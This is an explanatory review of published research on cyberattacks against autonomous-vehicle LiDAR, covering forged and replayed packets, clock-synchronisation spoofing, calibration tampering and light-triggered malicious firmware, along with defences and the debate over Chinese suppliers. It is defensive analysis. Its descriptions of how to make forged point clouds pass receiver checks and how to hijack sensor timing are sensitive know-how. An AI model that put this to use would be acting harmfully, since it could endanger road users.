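The crudest attack over the network is denial of service, which aims to make the receiver unusable by overwhelming it. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of DoS Attack into LiDAR Ethernet*, studied the packets of a Velodyne VLP-16, replaced their contents with meaningless values and flooded the network with them. False packets take up network capacity and processing time, and the receiver drops genuine packets too once its buffer is full. A MAC would let the receiver reject false packets, but only after they arrived, so a defence also needs a switch or firewall that limits what each device can send. The experiment concerns disruption of the data stream and does not show that attackers could use forged packets to make a car perceive a scene they chose.

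*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined this more ambitious attack. The Trojans are hidden malicious changes to a sensor's hardware or software. In the driving tests, though, a separate program intercepted the data between the simulated sensor and the driving software, so the results also apply to an attacker who controls that part of the network. The attacker in the study sees only the raw packets of one LiDAR. They have the sensor's data sheet and can assume it is mounted level, but don't know where on the car it sits, which other sensors the car has or how its software works.

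A surprising amount can be inferred from the packets alone. The timestamps give the rate at which the sensor turns. The lowest beams mostly hit the road, so a beam pointing down at an angle φ that measures a distance ρ gives the sensor's height:

h = ρ sin φ

For example, a beam that points 15° down and measures 7 m puts the sensor about 1.8 m above the road. To find other vehicles, the team ran a small detection network on the stolen point cloud. It found only 57% of the real objects and reported many false ones. But an attacker can wait for a good opportunity, so the team considered only objects that had appeared in several successive sweeps, lay roughly ahead and were 5 to 40 m away. The object selected this way was real at least 90% of the time.

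The packet format restricts what the attacker can change. A measurement's place in the packet determines its angle, so the attacker can't freely move a point sideways. They can alter its distance, erase it or fill in a distance where the sensor had detected nothing. To add an object, they work out which beams would have hit it and overwrite those beams' distances. To remove one, they replace its points with estimates of the background, based on the surrounding points. Unlike laser jamming, this leaves no gap or cloud of scattered points.

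Hallyburton and colleagues defined four checks that a receiver could run and designed their changes to pass them:

- The number of points must not exceed the sensor's maximum, which is one per beam direction, or two if it reports two returns.
- The number must not fall below a minimum, since most beams normally hit something.
- The interval between packets must match the expected one. If y is the deviation and σ its usual spread, (y/σ)² has to stay below a threshold.
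- Where there are two returns, the second must not be nearer than the first.

A fake wall of points five metres ahead of the car can pass all four checks. They limit how much an attacker can change at once, but they don't test whether the scene is real.

In a driving simulator, the team tested two of its attacks on version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo, which combined camera and LiDAR data. In the first, a false object in a clear lane made the car brake hard. In the second, a replay attack, the attacker stores recent sweeps and sends them again with new timestamps. The attacker plays them backwards from the sweep the car has just received, because starting with the oldest would make the scene jump. Apollo then failed to detect a stopped car ahead and drove into it. Neither attack required information about the objects in the scene.

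### How fusion designs differed

The camera was working normally when Apollo crashed. Many fusion systems use the camera mainly to confirm what the LiDAR has located, because a flat image gives a poor measure of distance. Hallyburton and colleagues showed this with EagerMOT, a published tracking program. 100-pixel errors in the camera's detections hardly affected it, but half-metre errors in the LiDAR's detections made it clearly worse.

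The arithmetic of tracking shows how a phantom can survive even if the camera never sees it. A tracker keeps a score L for each possible object, which is the logarithm of the odds that the object is real. Each matching detection raises the score. If a sensor should have detected the object with probability P but didn't, the score changes by

ΔL = log(1 − P)

which is negative. With a camera that detects 90% of objects, each miss lowers the score by 2.3. If the LiDAR detection raises it by 3 in every frame, the score still climbs, and the tracker confirms the phantom. False points that move smoothly earn a high score because they match the tracker's prediction.

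One of the team's two defences keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects an object when the scores differ too much. This works against a phantom on an empty road, but not against an attack that moves a real object's points closer along the LiDAR's line of sight. The object's box in the image covers every position along that line, so a car 30 m away and a phantom 10 m away can fit the same box. The camera also detects something in that direction, and both scores rise.

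The second defence also estimates each object's distance using the camera image. It tracks objects separately with each sensor and compares the two sets of tracks. A distance estimate from one image is rough, but it can be accurate enough to show that an object isn't where the altered LiDAR data put it.

The team ran all the attacks on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which the attack made the software perceive more danger in at least one frame, first for KITTI and then for nuScenes.

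| Attack on the LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with separate scores | Separate tracks compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
| Forward replay | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 8% / 2% |
| Reverse replay | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
| Real object moved along line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |

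Ordinary fusion helped considerably against simple false objects but hardly at all when the attacker moved a real one. Comparing separate tracks was clearly the best defence against phantoms. The paper's introduction slightly overstates how well this defence worked by putting the rate of safety-critical incidents below 5% for every attack, since reverse replay still succeeded in 14% of the KITTI scenes.

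The measure counts only danger that the software perceives and that isn't real. An attack that hides a car makes the scene look safer, so it scores close to zero however dangerous it is. Counting missed objects gives a different ranking. When the attack removed an object from KITTI scenes, the LiDAR-only system missed an extra 0.49 tracked objects per frame on average. Ordinary fusion missed only an extra 0.06, because the camera could still sustain the track. The two designs meant to be more secure missed an extra 0.42 and 0.43, almost as many as the system with no camera. When the sensors disagree, these designs can't distinguish a phantom reported by one sensor from a real object lost by the other. They always treat the object as a phantom, so an attacker who knows this can use the defence to make the system discard a real car.

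Rejecting every disputed object is therefore a poor rule for a moving car. Slowing down while the sensors disagree would be safer, though it would cause some unnecessary braking, and the study did not test it. The study also used only recordings and a simulator, which the team attributes to the cost of the 32- and 64-channel sensors, more than $30,000 and $75,000 respectively. In a recording, braking for a false object can't change what the car's sensors measure next. The team also notes that a detection network may be too demanding for the hardware an attacker would have inside a sensor. This matters less for attacks that don't require knowledge of the scene, including the two that worked on Apollo.

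The removal attack may be the most troubling for a training set. If the attacker changes the packets before the recorder receives them, the file contains a complete, correctly formatted point cloud of the road without the car that was there. The attack can continue throughout every drive for as long as the attacker has access. The camera recording would still show the car, so an annotator who works from both sensors could catch the removal. An attacker who sends false packets only to the driving computer leaves different traces, because the recorder keeps the genuine data, which doesn't match what the computer received.

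### How an attacker could reach the network

These attacks assume that the attacker is already on the LiDAR's network, and the published evidence for gaining that access is weaker than the evidence for the attacks themselves. Hallyburton and colleagues list wireless connections, compromised software updates and the supply chain as possible routes. In the best-known case, from 2015, hackers took control of several systems in a Jeep through its internet connection. This shows that attackers can enter a car remotely, but the Jeep had no LiDAR network. The team also describes weaknesses that it attributes to reports from major car suppliers, but the source it cites is a survey of attacks on smart devices, which is indirect evidence at best.

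An attacker's access to a LiDAR depends heavily on how the car's network is laid out. If the sensor is cabled directly to the driving computer, an attacker in the entertainment system has no obvious way to send it a request. If it shares a switch with other devices, an attacker could start from any of them unless the switch keeps their traffic apart. An attacker who has already taken over the driving computer has little need to forge packets, since they can change the data or the driving commands there. Packet attacks are therefore most useful to someone with less access, such as control of a switch or of a device hidden between the sensor and its cable.

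Cars that collect training data may be easier targets than cars sold to customers. Engineers connect laptops to them, swap sensors and adjust settings between drives, so they have good reasons to leave interfaces open. Ouster's relaxed reset policy exists for this kind of work. A weakness a manufacturer has removed from its production cars could persist in the vehicles that collect their training data, but nobody appears to have surveyed how such fleets set up their sensor networks.

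Published vulnerabilities are of limited help in judging the risk. *CVE-2025-49184* (2025), an advisory from the German sensor manufacturer SICK AG, reports that missing authorisation of configuration settings could let a remote attacker gather sensitive information. The vulnerability is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, but the rating assigns no impact on data integrity. It affects industrial analytics programs, such as those for baggage and parcels, not LiDARs in cars. The advisory shows that a sensor company can overlook access control, which is a reason to test automotive products, but it does not show that those products have the same flaw.

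Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) concerns a different network inside the car. It reports seven flaws, confirmed on commercial hardware, in CAN XL, the latest version of the system a vehicle's computers use to exchange messages. The flaws don't give an attacker a way into the car, but someone who already controls one computer on the network could use them to replace messages, cut off another computer or send different information to different systems. Few production vehicles use CAN XL so far, and it carries only about 20 megabits a second, far too little for the point clouds described here. The flaws would matter more for messages to the brakes or driver-assistance systems, which an attacker could falsify even if every LiDAR packet arrived intact. The researchers have proposed changes to the standard, and one manufacturer has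 already released a fix.

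## Wrong clocks and wrong calibration

Driving software calculates where a LiDAR point is in the world from its measured distance, the angle of the beam, the sensor's position on the car and the car's position at the time of the measurement, which it looks up from the timestamp. An attacker who changes a clock or a calibration value can therefore make the software place objects in the wrong location without altering the measured distances.

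### How sensors share a clock

Car cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second, while LiDARs make 10 to 20 sweeps. Fusion software matches images with sweeps by comparing their timestamps, so the sensors' clocks have to agree. Ouster's *Time Synchronization* lists three time sources for a LiDAR: its own oscillator, an electrical pulse from a device such as a satellite receiver, and the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which distributes time over the network.

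In PTP, all devices follow one device called the grandmaster. Switches along the way pass on its time and, as Ouster explains, correct for the delays that they and the cables add. This can keep clocks within a microsecond of each other. In the basic exchange, the grandmaster sends a message at time t₁ and the sensor receives it at t₂ by its own clock. The sensor replies at t₃, and the grandmaster receives the reply at t₄. If both messages take equally long, the sensor's clock is ahead by

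o = [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2

and the sensor corrects itself by that amount. An attacker who holds up only the grandmaster's messages, by 200 milliseconds, makes the result 100 milliseconds too high. The sensor then sets a correct clock back by 100 milliseconds.

The other method is to become the grandmaster. Devices choose the one that advertises the best clock, and gPTP, the version of PTP common in cars, has no built-in cryptographic authentication. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried this on a network of four small computers. One replayed camera recordings from KITTI, another replayed the LiDAR recordings, a third paired the two for fusion, and the fourth advertised a superior clock. Once the others accepted the fourth as grandmaster, it repeatedly set the time back by 0.2 seconds. The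 camera and LiDAR computers stopped sending until their clocks caught up, then resumed at slightly different moments. The fusion computer then paired images and LiDAR sweeps that had similar timestamps but came from different moments.

The mismatch arose because the two computers recovered differently. If a false grandmaster shifts every clock by the same amount, images and sweeps still match. To create a lasting mismatch, the attacker has to affect one sensor more than the other, for example by delaying the time messages on one cable or changing the timestamps inside one sensor. The pauses in the experiment would also be a fairly obvious warning.

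### How a timing error moves an object

Shahriar and colleagues used a common pairing rule. For each camera image with timestamp t_C, the software finds the LiDAR sweep with the nearest timestamp t_L and accepts the pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

where τ, the tolerance, was 100 milliseconds. The rule doesn't involve the contents of the image or the sweep. If a LiDAR stamps its sweeps 100 milliseconds late, the software can pair each one with an image taken 100 milliseconds after it and find no difference at all between the timestamps.

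At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 3 m in that time. A parked vehicle ahead would appear 3 m farther away in the sweep than in the image. An oncoming car at the same speed would appear 6 m farther away, while one travelling ahead at the same speed would appear at almost the same distance in both. *The Syncline Model* (Jellum, Bryne and colleagues, 2022) points out that the fusion error depends on the vehicle's motion as well as the size of the timing error. Mapping software that uses the false timestamp to look up the car's position would place the whole sweep 3 m too far along the road.

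Timing also matters within a sweep. At ten sweeps a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 m during each sweep, and software uses a record of the car's movement to correct the resulting distortion. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) proposes falsifying that record, for instance with false satellite navigation signals. The correction then distorts the point cloud, even though the sensor measured every point correctly.

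### What late data do to fusion

Shahriar and colleagues also tested three published fusion models on recordings, delaying the camera, the LiDAR or both by up to five frames. Two of the models, MVXNet (tested on KITTI) and BEVFusion (tested on nuScenes), detect objects. The table gives their mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections.

| Model and object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late |
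|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

One frame is about 100 milliseconds in KITTI, but may be longer in nuScenes, whose labelled frames are half a second apart. Delaying the camera had almost no effect on MVXNet, and delaying it by one frame lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by only 7.4%. When both sensors were one frame late, that score fell to 9.6.

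The third model, MMF-JDT, tracks cars from frame to frame. A three-frame camera delay reduced its tracking accuracy, which penalizes missed cars, false detections and confused identities, by 73%. When both sensors were five frames late, accuracy fell by only 1.4%, compared with 60.5% when the delays varied at random. That small loss understates the risk, because a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m in those five frames.

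Shahriar and colleagues conclude that detection relies mainly on LiDAR and tracking mainly on the camera. The evidence for tracking is weak because it comes from one model. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) also tested tracking and found LiDAR delays more damaging. Camera delays lowered the tracking robustness score by only 10% to 20%.

Not every detector depends mainly on LiDAR. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) delayed the inputs of four detectors by 200 to 1,600 milliseconds in four KITTI driving scenes. The table shows recall, the share of real objects detected, in city traffic at about 50 km/h.

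| Detector | Where it combines the sensors | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | After each sensor has proposed objects | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | In stages, one sensor narrowing the search for the other | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| EPNet | After extracting features from each sensor's data | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| VirConv-L | In the raw data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

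When recall is low, many of the cars counted as missed may have been detected in their old positions, which can still cause a collision. The study counted a detection only if the volume shared by the detected and true boxes was more than half their combined volume. If a box of length L is displaced lengthwise by s, the ratio is (L − s)/(L + s), so a 4 m car has to be detected within 1.3 m of its true position. At 50 km/h, the test car travels 2.8 m in 200 milliseconds, more than twice that distance.

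Finkenzeller and colleagues suggest that combining raw data, known as early fusion, makes a detector more resilient. Their results for VirConv-L support this, but it was the only early-fusion detector they tested. MVXNet, which Shahriar and colleagues also classify as early fusion, lost most of its score after a single frame. The two studies scored detections differently, but early fusion alone doesn't seem to be enough protection.

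Shahriar and colleagues tried a replay attack, like the one that made Apollo crash, on Autoware in a simulator. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They have not tried the attack on a real car, where ordinary network delays would make the timing harder to control.

### Calibration values and where they are stored

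Internal calibration describes the sensor itself, chiefly the exact angle of each beam. External calibration gives the sensor's position on the car and the direction it faces. A stored direction that is wrong by 1° has the same effect as tape that bends the light by 1°, moving a point 50 m away sideways by

50 m × tan 1° ≈ 0.87 m

A horizontal rotation error of 1° would shift an object 100 m away by 1.75 m, enough to place a vehicle in the wrong lane. A vertical error of 1° would make the road surface 50 m ahead appear 0.87 m too high or too low. Rotation errors grow with distance and affect a parked car as much as a moving one, whereas timing errors grow with speed and disappear when nothing is moving.

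The LiDAR matters more than the camera here too. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, rotated either the LiDAR by 3° or the camera by 3° in the opposite direction, which produces the same mismatch between them. Four leading detectors lost much more accuracy when the LiDAR was rotated than when the camera was. Software that recalibrates sensors automatically usually moves the LiDAR points to fit the image. If the camera's calibration is wrong, this misaligns correct LiDAR data, so tampering with a camera setting could displace the data from both sensors.

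Internal calibration usually comes from the manufacturer. Ouster lets software read the beam angles over the network but lists no request for changing them. This protects the copy in the sensor but not any copy on the car's computer or in the archive. Hesai supplies each OT128 LiDAR with its own file of angle corrections. Programs that read the recordings have to apply such files, and it's easy to make honest mistakes. In a MathWorks support thread, *HesaiFileReader firetime correction implementation*, a user learned that the reader accepts the angle file but doesn't automatically correct for the lasers' slightly different firing times.

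External calibration depends on how the sensor is mounted, so each car needs its own measurement. QNX's *Synchronizing Sensor Timestamps* shows the sensor's position and direction in a plain configuration file on the computer, next to the line that selects its clock. Anyone who can edit such a file could change all three. Ouster sensors also store text that users can edit, such as calibration notes. Driving software should check any values kept there before relying on them.

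A wrong calibration value affects every recording made until someone corrects it. Annotators may draw an accurate box around a car's LiDAR points, but the box will be misplaced when software uses the wrong external calibration to transfer it to the camera image. With a 1° error, the box for a car 50 m away lands 0.87 m to one side, about half the car's width. A model trained to locate vehicles from images would learn from these misplaced labels. Developers can often repair the damage by recomputing the positions, because the measured distances are still correct. To do so, they must have kept the raw data and know the right value and when it changed.

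### Tampering, drift and installation errors

Most calibration errors are probably innocent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists vibration, heat and ageing among the causes of sensor faults. An installer can also mistype an angle or fit a bracket slightly crooked. In the point cloud, a 1° slip in the LiDAR's position looks the same as a 1° change to its calibration file.

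The stored calibration file helps to distinguish a bent bracket, tampering and a mistyped value. If a bracket bends, the measurements no longer fit the calibration, but the file stays the same. If someone tampers with the file, its contents change without a repair or recalibration to explain it. A mistyped value has been wrong since installation. Timing is weaker evidence. Drift is usually gradual, but a pothole can move a sensor at once, and an attacker could change the file in small steps. The same sudden change in many cars would point to a shared file or update rather than to their brackets.

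Nobody appears to have published an attack on a car's calibration file. In the closest experiment, *ConfuSense*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2025) changed sensor settings on drones and sent them more than 30 m off course. But drones depend on different sensors and control software from cars.

### Checks on time and calibration

Authenticating the time messages with a MAC would stop a device without the key from posing as the grandmaster, but an attacker could still delay genuine messages, whose tags would remain valid. Encryption doesn't prevent this either, as *Encryption is Futile* (2018) showed by identifying PTP messages in encrypted traffic from their statistical pattern and delaying them selectively. The paper argues that no protocol can entirely prevent an attacker from slowing one direction of a link, although knowing the network's normal delays can limit the damage.

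*PTPsec* (2024) compares the travel times of messages over redundant paths to detect a delay on one of them. It detected and countered every attack in its hardware tests, but it needs a second path, which a sensor connected by a single cable doesn't have.

Limiting how fast a clock may change also helps. *A Security Analysis and Revised Security Extension for the Precision Time Protocol* (2016) describes a default limit of 0.5 milliseconds per second in the widely used program ptpd. At that rate, an attacker would need 200 seconds to shift a clock by 100 milliseconds. But the clocks in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment also ran ptpd and still followed the false grandmaster's jumps. Ouster says its sensors have a PTP setting that makes them jump to the grandmaster's time whenever the difference exceeds one second.

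An independent clock can expose both jumps and slow shifts. An oscillator that drifts by 10 parts per million gains or loses only 36 milliseconds in an hour, so a 100-millisecond change within minutes would stand out. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes software that can report both the computer's time and the LiDAR's PTP time for each packet. An Ouster data sheet distributed by Clearpath Robotics lists a delay of less than 10 milliseconds before the sensor outputs its data, so a gap of 100 milliseconds between the two times should raise an alarm. The comparison is of little use if the computer takes its time from the same false grandmaster.

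The car's motion provides a check that doesn't rely on PTP. When the car starts to turn, the scene in the point cloud should begin rotating just as the car's gyroscope registers the turn. The gyroscope must have its own clock. The motion sensor inside an Ouster LiDAR shares a timer with the laser measurements, so a false time would shift both together.

Shahriar and colleagues built a detector that compares features of camera and LiDAR data over three successive messages. For constant delays, they report a probability of 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes that it rates an attacked example as more suspicious than a normal one. For random delays, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.88. These results are good for a warning system but don't justify braking on every alarm. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

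Motion can also reveal calibration errors. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to approach parallel to its path. If the LiDAR is turned by 1°, they also appear to move sideways by about 17 cm for every 10 m driven. *FlowCalib* trains a network to recognise this pattern without a camera or a known target. Tahiraj and colleagues trained it on errors of 0.5° to 5° and used the dataset's labels to remove moving objects, which a car on the road would have to identify itself. Smaller errors may need a comparison between sensors. *RobustCalib* (2023) aligned LiDAR and camera on nuScenes with an average error of 0.114°, which shifts a point 50 m away by about 10 cm. An attacker could hide a change of that size, but it would do little harm.

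Signing the calibration file would reveal unauthorised edits directly. The signed data should include the sensor's serial number, because an attacker could otherwise substitute a genuine file from another unit with different beam angles. For external calibration, the signed data should also identify the car, and a version number would let the software reject an old file that was valid before the sensor was moved. Signatures on the sensor's firmware would not protect a file stored on the car's computer, so the driving software has to check the file's signature and these details each time it loads the file. Even a valid file goes out of date when a bracket bends, so the car still needs the motion check.

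## Malicious code inside the sensor and the dispute over suppliers

An attacker who has altered the program inside a LiDAR can add a pedestrian to its data, or remove one, before the sensor attaches a message authentication code (MAC), so the false data will pass every later check of their origin. Researchers demonstrated such code on a real sensor in 2026. By then, American politicians were debating whether to restrict LiDARs from China, partly out of fear that a manufacturer might hide such code in its products. Chinese companies sell most of the world's LiDARs.

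### Why authentication doesn't stop it

Hallyburton and Pajic placed their malicious code after the distance calculation and before the sensor published the point cloud. An attacker in that position does not need to learn the secret key, because the sensor applies it to the altered distances.

A tamper-resistant chip can stop someone from copying the key, but it will authenticate whatever the firmware sends it. Authenticating the detector's raw signal instead would be difficult, because the firmware has to filter that signal and convert it into distances, and a tag computed on the raw signal would no longer match the result.

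A sensor that constantly produced phantoms would fail its factory tests, so malicious code would probably lie dormant until something activated it. Hallyburton and Pajic considered several kinds of trigger. With a timer, the attacker can't control where the car is when the code activates, and this may happen during testing. Code that waits for a particular scene has to analyse the sensor's data, which uses processing power and could attract attention. A network message requires access that the car may block. Light is more practical because a LiDAR has to receive light to work.

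### How the code could get in

A component supplier or contract manufacturer could add malicious code or a malicious circuit while making a chip or assembling a board. A LiDAR's lasers, detectors and chips come from suppliers in many countries. Researchers cited by Hallyburton and Pajic built a malicious analogue circuit that stayed inactive until a rare event and escaped ordinary functional tests. Reading the firmware would not reveal such a circuit.

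A firmware vendor has easier access, because outside companies often write the proprietary programs in LiDARs and the carmaker rarely inspects them. Malicious instructions are also hard to recognise in these programs, because legitimate signal processing routinely discards some returns and adjusts others.

After the sale, an attacker could use the update channel, for example by taking over the server that distributes new firmware. The remaining route is the maintenance interface, which technicians use to write calibration values and change settings. These interfaces often stay open in the field, as Ouster's do by default, and receive less scrutiny than the main program.

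A compromised supplier, vendor or update server could affect every sensor of a given model, while someone with a laptop in a workshop can reach only the cars serviced there. One workshop may be enough if a company collects its training data with only a few dozen cars. The evidence for all four routes consists of argument and of cases involving other devices. Nobody appears to have publicly documented malicious code in a LiDAR on sale.

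### What firmware signing leaves open

Manufacturers sign firmware so that a device can check the signature and reject any program without a valid one. Hallyburton and Pajic identify three gaps in this protection for LiDARs.

A car's main driving computer typically checks each program as it starts, but its sensors may not. If a sensor also doesn't prove to the computer which program it is running, the computer has to accept the point cloud without verifying the software that produced it.

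A signature also protects the file only after it is signed. Malicious code that a firmware vendor adds before then will carry a valid signature, as will any malicious code signed with a stolen key.

Finally, the signature usually covers the main program but not the calibration tables, configuration values and other data that also determine what the sensor reports. An attacker who changes this data, for example by raising the sensor's minimum range, may not need malicious code.

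Manufacturers could close the enforcement gap by giving sensors the checks that the main computer already has, and could protect the settings by signing more files. Malicious code inserted before signing is harder to address, because the signature is genuine.

### The 2026 experiment

In his 2023 study of Trojans, Hallyburton altered simulated sensor data. For the new study, he and Pajic put malicious code into an Ouster OS1-128. Ouster's engineers helped them modify the firmware in a closed test environment. The code did nothing until the sensor picked up a particular pattern of light from a handheld device. It could then add points in the shape of a person, remove the points of a real object or put the sensor into a fault state.

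Indoors, the light activated the code from about 150 ft (46 m), whether the operator pointed it at the sensor or bounced it off a wall or ceiling. It also worked up a stairwell, from as far as three floors below. Outdoors, it worked from about 300 ft (91 m). From the roadside, it activated the code in a sensor on a car passing at up to about 35 mph (56 km/h). An attempt through the window of a commercial building failed.

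The light had to reach the sensor for less than half a second, during which a car at 35 mph travels about 6 m. In the roadside laser attacks by Sato and colleagues, the equipment had to track the LiDAR for as long as the pedestrian was to stay hidden. If someone has already installed the malicious code, it removes the need for this prolonged tracking, which is the most difficult part of attacking a moving car.

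Hallyburton and Pajic report that activation "ultimately" succeeded in every case. They published a selection of conditions without a count of attempts, so the results show that activation is possible over this range but not how often it works. Outdoors, the code sometimes activated by accident, which they attribute to sunlight, but they don't say how often. Accidental activation would be a serious problem for an attacker, since phantoms on an ordinary test drive could lead engineers to examine the sensor. A more distinctive light pattern would probably make such accidents rarer.

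To test whether software would detect the false person as a real one, the team trained an object detector on 7,438 labelled indoor scenes from the same model of LiDAR and ran it on two recordings of attacks. In the first recording, it detected the false person in every frame in which the figure was walking. In the second, it detected the false person in 6,148 of 8,006 frames, or 77%. Its average confidence in the false person was 0.35 in the first recording and 0.37 in the second, compared with a median of 0.21 for real people in the same recordings.

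The comparison with real people is weaker than it looks. The detector seems to have performed poorly in surroundings unlike those in its training data, so a low score for a real person may reflect the detector's limitations more than the quality of the forgery. It had also learned only one class of object, "person", so it could not assign any other label. The team treats this as a limited check that the false points survive one stage of perception.

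A simple test of point density did not expose the forgery. Points on an object spread out in proportion to its distance from the sensor. The false person, 2.0 m away, had points 1.3 cm apart, or 0.65 cm per metre of distance. Real people 3.7 m away had points 2.3 cm apart, or 0.62 cm per metre. Because the malicious code creates the points, it can give them whatever spacing will pass a filter.

The team then tested all three effects on a tactical (military) autonomous vehicle that was following satellite-navigation waypoints. It carried an OS1-128 and cameras and ran its normal driving software. The operator activated the code from about 100 ft (30 m) away. When the LiDAR went into its fault state and stopped sending data, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When false people appeared across its path, it tried to drive around them and eventually abandoned its mission. When the code removed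 the LiDAR points for a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel.

The emergency stop was a sensible response to a missing point cloud, although the operators could not have distinguished the attack from an ordinary fault without examining the sensor closely. The collision is more worrying because the vehicle had no safe response to a complete, plausible point cloud with an object left out. Its cameras were working normally. Hallyburton and Pajic inferred that the vehicle relied mainly on LiDAR for nearby obstacles, but they did not examine the driving software to confirm this.

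The team demonstrated each effect on the vehicle once, and an agreement with a partner prevents them from releasing the video. A robotaxi has different software and might have slowed down for a barrel that only its cameras detected. The team did not measure how well any defence worked. They also did not breach a supply chain, since Ouster, an American competitor of Hesai, cooperated throughout. The experiment is strong evidence of what malicious code could do inside a LiDAR, but it did not test how hard it would be to get the code there.

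The study did not cover training data either. To put false people into many recorded scenes, an attacker would have to activate the code repeatedly or keep it active all the time, which would make it much easier to find in testing.

### The case against Chinese LiDAR, and Hesai's reply

*Laser Focus* (2024), a memo from the Washington policy institute Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), had already described a scenario in which a manufacturer, under pressure from its government, hides code in its LiDARs and later activates it with light from the ground, an aircraft or a satellite. The 2026 experiment showed that the basic mechanism works, but it used a modified American sensor, so it is not evidence that any Chinese company has done this.

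FDD bases its suspicion of Chinese manufacturers on their legal position and market share. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and Hesai has told investors that the government "may influence or intervene" in its operations at any time. FDD puts the Chinese share of global LiDAR sales at more than 80%. These are reasons to worry about what a manufacturer could be made to do, whether or not its sensors contain anything malicious.

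The debate often combines three fears: that the sensors will send data to China, that someone will switch them off remotely, and that they will report false measurements. These involve different technical abilities, and the evidence for them differs.

**Espionage.** FDD cites an Estonian intelligence bulletin about an unnamed Chinese LiDAR manufacturer that planned to transfer all the environmental data from vehicles in Estonia to a database in China. *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act*, a statement from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, mentions a case in which Chinese-connected vehicles sent about 90% of their data packets to servers in China. Both examples concern companies or vehicles with their own means of sending data abroad, so neither shows a LiDAR secretly doing so from somebody else's car.

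Hesai's evidence is strongest on this point. Hesai (2023) stated in a press release that its LiDARs cannot store point clouds or transmit them wirelessly, and send them only by cable to the car's computer. The German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland assessed the Pandar128, a LiDAR for robotaxis, and concluded that it could neither store point cloud data nor send any out of the vehicle. Another testing organisation, DEKRA, picked a Pandar128 and an AT128 at random from Hesai's factory, took them apart, and found no wireless transmission of point clouds and no capacity to store them.

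That is good evidence about the sensors examined, but the car's computer may have its own internet connection. Hesai also describes the cable as one-way. This can be true only of the point cloud, because according to the company's manual for a Pandar128 model, the sensor and the receiver exchange random numbers to set up a shared key. A carmaker worried about espionage would therefore also need to control what the sensor can reach through the car's network.

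**Remote shutdown.** The most relevant incident began at midnight UTC on 1 March 2024, when two Hesai models started calculating their timestamps incorrectly because the firmware did not allow for the leap year. According to FDD, the fault affected several hundred autonomous vehicles in China and the United States and kept some fleets off the road for more than 24 hours. Zoox, an American robotaxi company, was the first to alert Hesai. FDD considers the fault almost certainly unintentional, but points out that neither Hesai's customers nor the organisations that certified its products had noticed it beforehand.

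The incident shows how quickly one fault in shared firmware can stop vehicles on two continents. It is weaker evidence that hidden code would escape detection, because engineers could have found the leap-year error by setting a sensor's clock forward but would have no comparable way to guess a secret pattern of light.

FDD's boldest claim is that a satellite could disable compromised sensors across an area the size of Manhattan, 60 square kilometres, in 0.3 seconds. It assumes a beam 5 m wide and 10 million pulses a second. The figure works out only if a single pulse is enough for each spot. In the 2026 experiment, the light had to last about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, the beam would need about two weeks to cover every spot in the area:

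(60,000,000 m² / 19.6 m²) × 0.4 s ≈ 1,200,000 s

Reflected light could activate sensors outside the beam, which would shorten this considerably, and a hostile manufacturer might design a faster trigger. Hallyburton and Pajic also think a single powerful source could in principle activate many sensors at once. Nobody has published a test of either idea.

Hesai's press release makes its strongest and least supported claim when it describes its LiDARs as certified "incapable of being used for cyber attacks". The findings it quotes concern storage, wireless transmission and the origin of components. Code that falsifies points doesn't need to store point clouds or use a radio, because it can receive its signal through the LiDAR's detector and send the false data over the normal cable. DEKRA's third finding, that American and European manufacturers supplied the key components, may reassure people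 who distrust Chinese chip makers, but it doesn't concern the firmware.

FDD argues that most cybersecurity certifications rely on documents from the manufacturer and rarely include a review of the source code. DEKRA was more thorough, choosing the sensors itself and opening them, but opening a sensor doesn't reveal how its software would respond to a particular signal. Hallyburton and Pajic also criticise the reliance on manufacturers' assurances, but they cite FDD's memo for this, so their criticism isn't independent support.

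Nobody has publicly produced a sensor from Hesai or any other Chinese company that contains malicious code. A more direct test may be under way at the Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* relays an August 2026 report by the technology news site TechCrunch, which cited two unnamed sources. They said the laboratory was looking for vulnerabilities in Chinese LiDARs and that one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry were paying for the work. The laboratory said it could not discuss the project.

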